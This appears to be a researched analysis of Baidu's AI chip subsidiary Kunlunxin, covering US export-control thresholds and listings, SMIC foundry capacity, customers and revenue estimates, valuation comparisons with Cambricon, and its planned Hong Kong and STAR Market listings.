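US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, using whichever number format gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits makes formats comparable, since a chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the strictest category, 3A090.a.

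Based on TechInsights' figure for its 16-bit peak, the P800 has a TPP of at least 345 × 16 = 5,520, which is 15% over the limit. Unless the published speed is wrong, no foundry subject to US rules could make the chip for Kunlunxin without a licence. Its transistor count wouldn't have helped either, since Nvidia's A100, which has a slightly lower peak, has 54 billion transistors.

The test dropped its condition about links in November 2023, and the P800 came out in 2024. If Samsung made the P800's processors, it may have done so before the change or under a licence, or it may have assessed the chip differently. No public information shows which of these happened.

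The published data are not enough to determine whether the US rules cover the Kunlun 2. Its peak performance is 128 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 256 TOPS at 8 bits, both of which give a TPP of 2,048. At that level, whether the rules apply depends on performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The density test stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

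| Area of the Kunlun 2 processor | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to about 346 mm² | 5.92 or more | strictest category (3A090.a) |
| about 346 to 640 mm² | 3.2 to 5.92 | second category (3A090.b), licence still needed for China |
| more than 640 mm² | less than 3.2 | below both thresholds |

Baidu hasn't published the area. For the M100, whose speed is also unknown, the calculation can't even begin.

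A company that needs a licence may still get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. But the bureau designed that policy around American products such as Nvidia's H200, and the change seems unlikely to help a Chinese competitor.

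### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of the remaining gap with a new rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also narrows the ways in which foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. This change matters most to Kunlunxin's manufacturing, since Kunlunxin and Baidu are both in Beijing.

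TSMC could previously establish that a Chinese design fell outside the controls by examining its computing power and other features. It can no longer do this for the affected customers, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16nm and below for customers without a licence. It will generally offer those customers only 28nm and 40nm, without HBM or advanced packaging. Orders through overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries get the same scrutiny. The US list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China.

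The 28nm process still on offer is two generations older than the one Samsung used for the Kunlun 1, and too old for a modern accelerator.

If Samsung still makes the P800, it matters more here. According to 박's account of a Financial Times report, Samsung told Chinese customers that it would stop some shipments until they had US licences. The newspaper named Kunlun as a Samsung customer. However, Samsung has not stopped all chips for the customers named, and the size of the halt is unconfirmed, so it is too early to conclude that P800 production has ended.

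### Is Kunlunxin on the Entity List?

As of early December 2026, no known Federal Register rule adds Kunlunxin (昆仑芯) or Baidu to the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of parties to whom nobody may send items covered by US export rules without a licence. Some accounts describe Kunlunxin as under US sanctions, and they usually mean this list.

That is weaker than a line-by-line check of the current list, which the Commerce Department publishes as Supplement No. 4 to Part 744 of the export rules. A supplier should check it for every name the company uses before shipping anything, because the list changes often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added 19 Chinese entries in a single rule that October. Still, the known restrictions on Kunlun chips don't depend on a listing, since the P800's speed means it would need a licence whoever had designed it.

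### The Pentagon's listing of Baidu

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Baidu to a different list, the 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", named after a section of a 2021 defence law. The Pentagon had published a very similar list in February and deleted it immediately without explanation, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

The definition is broad enough to include companies that are only affiliated with the Chinese military, as well as those it owns or controls. It also includes companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) reports that Deputy War Secretary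 Steve Feinberg determined that the listed companies met the definition. The list names companies without explaining why each was included, so it is little evidence of what Baidu has done for the military.

China's foreign ministry accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised measures to defend Chinese companies. Beijing hadn't announced any specific retaliation by 11 June, when WilmerHale published its analysis. Several of the newly listed companies said they were considering lawsuits. They seem unlikely to win, because courts generally defer to the government on these designations and the Pentagon has so far successfully defended its use of the law.

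The direct legal effects are on Pentagon purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with a listed company. From 30 June 2027 it also can't sign contracts for goods or services that include a listed company's products, except when those products are components of a larger product. This second ban would cover a P800 card, for example, but not necessarily a server that another company built with P800s.

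Kunlunxin isn't among the new entries that WilmerHale lists, but the contracting bans still apply to it because Baidu controls it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) notes that the bans extend to companies that a listed company controls. Kunlunxin loses almost nothing in practice, because the Pentagon was never going to buy its cards.

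Baidu's designation on the 1260H list doesn't put Baidu or Kunlunxin on the Entity List. A Commerce Department rule from September 2025 extends restrictions on an Entity List company to businesses in which it owns at least 50%, but the department suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. The rule doesn't use the 1260H list, so Baidu's designation can't trigger it.

Being on a Pentagon list carries indirect risks. Holland & Knight (2026) warn that companies dealing with a listed business may run into export restrictions on military users, and that a listing makes a later ban on US investment more likely. A foundry or software supplier might also drop a customer whose parent is listed to avoid the trouble.

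### What this does to supply

If foreign foundries stop making its chips, Kunlunxin will depend on SMIC, like almost every other Chinese AI chipmaker. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. James reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. That figure covers the whole company, including its many older production lines, so it is weak evidence of how full the 7nm lines are.

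SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* independently estimates that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calls these figures conservative.

By a rough calculation, 1% of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity, or 600 wafers a month, would give Kunlunxin enough chips each year for several clusters the size of Baidu's 32,000-card one. This assumes the M100 has one processor as large as the A100's, so about 60 fit on a wafer. Kunlunxin would get 216,000 chips a year if half of them work, or 108,000 if only a quarter do.

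Kunlunxin seems to be limited less by SMIC's total capacity than by its priority among SMIC's customers. Huawei needs advanced wafers for both its phones and its accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else, which suggests that memory could run short before processors do. Every large accelerator needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and an all-Chinese M100 would need a domestic supplier if it uses HBM. The most likely supplier is CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, which came to HBM years after its Korean rivals.

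The same restrictions bring Kunlunxin customers. In August 2026 Baidu told investors that the chip business had good prospects because local buyers would have no alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Baidu полагается на производство ИИ-чипов Kunlunxin на фоне запретов США* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since buyers can also turn to Huawei and the other companies in SMIC's queue. But the November rule did remove one more alternative. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies that had planned to rent Nvidia chips abroad on that scale now have more reason to buy at home, but Kunlunxin can supply them only if it can get enough chips made.

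## Customers, funding and the planned stock market listing

Baidu owns most of Kunlunxin and has historically bought most of its chips. 中金在线's *昆仑芯IPO* (2026), a republished investment commentary, cites a Chinese regulatory filing for Baidu's 57.67% stake and reports 57 shareholders in all. Baidu held over 70% in late 2022. The commentary has more detail on the company's finances than any other public account, but it mixes facts from filings with rumours and its own rough calculations.

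### Who pays whom

Baidu buys Kunlun cards for its search engine, its cloud and its self-driving cars. Outside customers also buy cards and run them in their own data centres, while others rent computing time on them from Baidu's cloud. Kunlunxin earns money from card sales, including sales to Baidu, and Baidu collects the rent.

Kunlunxin's prospectus is still confidential, so there is no audited figure for its revenue or for its profit or loss. These are the best substitutes:

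| | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | over 1 billion yuan | press report |
| Revenue, 2025 | over 2 billion yuan | press report from mid-December 2025, before the year ended |
| Revenue, 2026 | $1.1 billion (about 7.5 billion yuan) | forecast by the bank JPMorgan |
| Share of sales outside Baidu | over half | a Kunlunxin executive, and JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 |

The first two figures come from news summaries on DoNews, a Chinese technology site, and the others from 中金在线. JPMorgan's forecast that revenue would grow sixfold to $1.1 billion implies a starting point of about 1.2 billion yuan, far below the 2 billion yuan reported for 2025. JPMorgan may have made its forecast before the higher figure came out, or it may count sales differently.

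The share of outside sales is also disputed. In January 2026 a Reuters story in The Standard described Kunlunxin as mainly supplying Baidu, and Reuters repeated this in June. But according to 中金在线, Kunlunxin's vice-president for research and development, 漆维, told an AI conference that outside business had overtaken supply to Baidu. JPMorgan put the outside share at almost nothing two years earlier. The Reuters description is background that may be out of date, and the executive had a listing to promote. An outside share of around half seems a reasonable guess for 2026.

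### Why "GPU cloud" revenue is not Kunlunxin's

Baidu's GPU cloud revenue, which is distinct from chip sales, rose 191% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier and 43% from the previous quarter, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026), which draws on Baidu's stock exchange filing. Growth had been 184% in the first quarter and 283% in the second, according to Pulse 2.0's *Baidu*.

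GPU cloud is Baidu's business of renting out AI accelerators. In its results a year earlier, Baidu (2025) called this income subscription revenue from AI accelerator infrastructure. Baidu doesn't break the revenue down by chip, so some of it may come from Nvidia cards.

When Baidu rents out P800 cards, the rent is revenue for its cloud business, not for Kunlunxin. For example, if Kunlunxin sold Baidu a server's worth of cards for 1 million yuan and Baidu rented them out for 500,000 yuan a year over four years, Kunlunxin would record 1 million yuan at the time of the sale, and the cloud business would record 2 million yuan over the four years. Baidu's group accounts would show only the rent, because they cancel out sales within the group. Adding Kunlunxin's revenue to the cloud business's would count the same cards twice.

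On the results call, Baidu's managers listed GPU cloud, Kunlunxin and MaaS ("model as a service", access to AI models that customers pay for by the token) as separate contributors to AI cloud infrastructure revenue. The three together made up more than half of that revenue, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (2026). The category brought in 8.2 billion yuan, so the three earned more than 4.1 billion.

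Baidu doesn't publish GPU cloud revenue in yuan, but it can be roughly estimated from AI cloud infrastructure revenue, which grew by 0.9 billion yuan between the second and third quarters. If GPU cloud accounted for all of that growth, a 43% rise would have taken it from about 2.1 to 3 billion yuan. That would leave at least 1.1 billion or so for MaaS and Kunlunxin's outside sales combined. JPMorgan's forecast implies outside chip sales of around 0.9 billion yuan a quarter, which is compatible with this estimate if revenue from the rest of the category didn't change.

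The rental boom helps Kunlunxin indirectly, since Baidu needs more accelerators to meet the demand. That demand looks fairly durable. According to a sponsored article on 财新网, Baidu reported that its three largest GPU cloud customers by contract value all signed multi-year renewals in 2026, one for six times the original term. More customers are also paying in advance.

### Buyers outside Baidu

The best-documented outside customer is China Mobile, the state-owned phone company. In August 2025 Kunlunxin's products ranked first in all three lots of China Mobile's tender for AI inference servers, leading to orders worth roughly 1 billion yuan. That is about half of Kunlunxin's reported annual revenue of just over 2 billion yuan, although the purchasing programme covered both 2025 and 2026.

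One of China Mobile's investment funds had bought shares in Kunlunxin a month earlier, so China Mobile was a buyer with a reason to want Kunlunxin to do well. First place in a tender is still better evidence of demand than a private deal would be.

中金在线 also names China Southern Power Grid, China Merchants Bank and the carmaker Geely as customers. According to 刘, Baidu's managers said in August 2026 that P800 deliveries ranged from a few dozen cards to tens of thousands, in industries including finance, energy and manufacturing.

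Orders from China's other large internet companies would matter more, because these companies buy accelerators in bulk and compete with Baidu in AI. An unnamed source named Tencent as an existing customer, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was considering Kunlunxin's chips. Both claims appear in The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Neither Tencent nor ByteDance has confirmed the claims. The size of any Tencent orders is also unknown, and they could be only a few hundred cards bought for testing.

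### Kunlunxin's share of the market

The market research firm IDC counted about 116,000 Kunlunxin cards shipped in China in 2025, about as many as Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker listed in Shanghai. Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, shipped many more. IDC's total for all Chinese vendors was about 1.65 million cards, according to DoNews' *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (2026).

| Vendor | Cards shipped in 2025 | Share of Chinese vendors' cards |
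|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend) | 812,000 | 49% |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 265,000 | 16% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 7% |
| Other Chinese vendors | about 341,000 | 21% |

Kunlunxin's share of the whole Chinese market was 2.9%, because Nvidia sold about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million cards. An old R200 counts the same as a P800 in these figures, and cards that went to Baidu are not separated from cards that went to outsiders. Baidu's own 32,000-card cluster equals more than a quarter of Kunlunxin's shipments for the year.

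The IDC count also casts doubt on the reported revenue. Dividing 2 billion yuan by 116,000 cards gives about 17,000 yuan, or $2,500, per card, which is very little for a data-centre accelerator. According to DoNews, Robin Li once said that a chip from another company cost $10,000, while Baidu could make its own for 20,000 yuan. Revenue may have been well above 2 billion yuan, or Kunlunxin may have sold many cards to its parent at close to cost. If Baidu did pay low prices, Kunlunxin's profit would depend heavily on how the two companies set them, which a prospectus should explain.

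### From 13 billion yuan to $50 billion

Kunlunxin's valuation grew slowly during its first four years as a separate company. The private equity firm CPE源峰 led the 2021 funding round, which valued the company at about 13 billion yuan. The electric carmaker BYD and several state-backed funds joined in 2023. In July 2025 Kunlunxin raised about $283 million, just under a tenth of its value at the time, from investors including BYD, China Mobile's fund and a Beijing government fund. The share of state money has grown with each stage, which may help Kunlunxin win orders from state-owned companies.

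| Date | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 13 billion yuan | investment round |
| July 2025 | 21 billion yuan (about $3 billion) | investment round |
| May 2026 | at least 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) | press report of a listing target |
| June 2026 | $50 billion (about 340 billion yuan) | press report of a listing target |

The value rose by about 60% between the two investment rounds. The $50 billion target reported in June 2026 is 16 times the 2025 valuation. Only the first two valuations are prices that investors are known to have paid. The Information, a technology news site, reported the $50 billion figure, citing two unnamed sources. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and Baidu didn't immediately comment.

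At that target valuation, Kunlunxin would be worth about a third more than Baidu, whose market value on 30 June was about HK$298 billion ($38 billion). Baidu's 57.67% stake would be worth $29 billion, or three quarters of Baidu's market value.

The gap has since widened. On 17 November Baidu's shares fell by more than 7% during trading to a record low, reducing its market value to about HK$190 billion (roughly $24 billion), according to 凤凰网's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Kunlunxin's target valuation was now twice that. At that valuation, Baidu's stake in Kunlunxin would be worth more than all of Baidu, even though Baidu also had 277 billion yuan (about $41 billion) in cash and investments before subtracting its debts.

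Investors often value a parent company at less than the sum of its parts, because they can't easily get at the value of those parts. Baidu's advertising business is also shrinking. But a discount this large suggests that many shareholders don't expect Kunlunxin to be worth $50 billion, or don't expect to benefit if it is.

### Is it worth that much?

The best argument for the price of 340 billion yuan is the comparison with Cambricon, which shipped about as many cards as Kunlunxin in 2025. Cambricon's market value passed 1 trillion yuan around the start of July 2026, so Kunlunxin looks cheap by that standard. Sales are also growing quickly, and US restrictions push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips.

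Brokers disagreed widely before the June report:

- Jefferies valued Kunlunxin at $16 billion to $23 billion.
- Nomura valued it at about $44 billion, which it based on 40% of Cambricon's market value.
- CCB International gave a range of $40 billion to $57 billion for different scenarios.

中金在线's table shows that CCB International's valuation range for Kunlunxin includes $50 billion, although the site says that figure is above every broker's range. Goldman Sachs calculated that Baidu's stake could be worth up to $22 billion if investors valued Kunlunxin as they value Cambricon. Given the size of Baidu's current stake, that implies about $38 billion for the whole company.

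One argument against the target valuation is that it is high relative to sales. It is 45 times JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 revenue and about 170 times the 2 billion yuan reported for 2025. If investors eventually valued Kunlunxin at 10 times sales, it would need annual revenue of $5 billion to justify the same valuation, more than four times the 2026 forecast. It would have to reach that revenue with limited access to foundries while competing with Huawei, which ships seven times as many cards.

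The comparison with Cambricon is also weaker than it looks. Cambricon is a listed company with audited accounts, and its share price is volatile, so any valuation based on that price is volatile too. Equal card counts are also poor evidence of equal revenue if Kunlunxin sells many of its cards to its parent, Baidu. On the published evidence, a $50 billion valuation looks optimistic because it depends on several years of very fast growth.

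### The listing so far

Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026, and Baidu announced it the next day. A confidential filing lets a company go through the exchange's review without publishing its accounts. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Chip Unit Kunlunxin Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) links the filing to China's push for domestic chips and to tighter US export controls. Several competitors were raising money at the same time, including Biren, which raised HK$5.58 billion in Hong Kong.

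Baidu said that Kunlunxin would remain its subsidiary and that the size and structure of the offering were undecided. If Baidu bought no new shares, Kunlunxin could increase its share count by about 15% before Baidu's stake fell below half. A parent company can keep control with less than half, so this is only a rough guide to how much Kunlunxin can raise without putting Baidu's control at risk.

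On 7 May Kunlunxin began preparing for a second listing, on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. It filed a notice of "tutoring", a stage before any listing application in which an investment bank prepares a company to meet mainland listing rules. The bank is CICC, whose investment arm bought shares in Kunlunxin in 2025.

The report of the $50 billion target followed on 28 June. In August Baidu's managers told investors that the listing process was still under way. On 3 November Baidu denied reports of a delay (可, 2026, *昆仑芯IPO推迟？百度回应*), but added that the rules on confidential filings prevented it from disclosing any progress.

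The denial adds little information, because Baidu had never announced a listing date and still had not done so in early December. A DoNews summary from December 2025 reported a plan to file in 2026 and complete the listing in 2027. Kunlunxin isn't late by that timetable, although some analysts had hoped for a listing in the second half of 2026.

### Buying chips to get shares

According to the June report, Kunlunxin asked some investors to buy chips worth three to seven times the amount they wanted to invest in shares. A source told the Chinese magazine Caijing, for example, that an investor who wanted 10 million yuan of shares had to buy 70 million yuan of chips.

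This is a bad deal for an investor who doesn't need chips. If the investor resold them at a 20% loss, they would lose 14 million yuan, and the shares would have to rise by 140% to make up for it. At the bottom of the range, the investor would buy 30 million yuan of chips, lose 6 million and need a 60% rise.

For a company that was going to buy accelerators anyway, the condition works more like a discount. If it buys 70 million yuan of chips and its 10 million yuan of shares gain 50%, it makes 5 million yuan, or about 7% of the price of the chips. That could be enough to make it choose Kunlunxin over a competitor.

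DoNews' *昆仑芯IPO，该轮到百度挑队友了* (2026) defends the idea by arguing that Kunlunxin needs shareholders with their own data centres and AI models more than it needs financial investors. It compares the terms to an October 2025 deal in which OpenAI agreed to install large numbers of AMD's chips and received the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD's shares. The comparison is only partly right, because OpenAI earns its AMD shares by installing chips and meeting other targets, while Kunlunxin's investors would have to pay for both the chips and the shares.

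Under the arrangement, customers would still receive and pay for Kunlunxin's chips, but their orders would no longer be evidence that they preferred the chips at the listed price. Customers might also buy earlier than they need to, which would raise sales before the listing and reduce them afterwards. According to 中金在线, the research firm Morningstar was among those warning that the condition could artificially inflate revenue.

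If Kunlunxin sold $1 billion of shares on these terms, it would receive $3 billion to $7 billion of chip orders, about three to six times its forecast revenue for 2026. It probably couldn't make that many chips quickly, so either the condition applies to a small part of the offering or the deliveries would take years.

Baidu hasn't confirmed the condition, and it is unclear whether any investor has accepted it. If the prospectus names the largest customers and describes their purchase agreements, investors can check how many of those customers also bought shares. Until then, repeat orders from customers who own no shares would be the best sign of independent demand.
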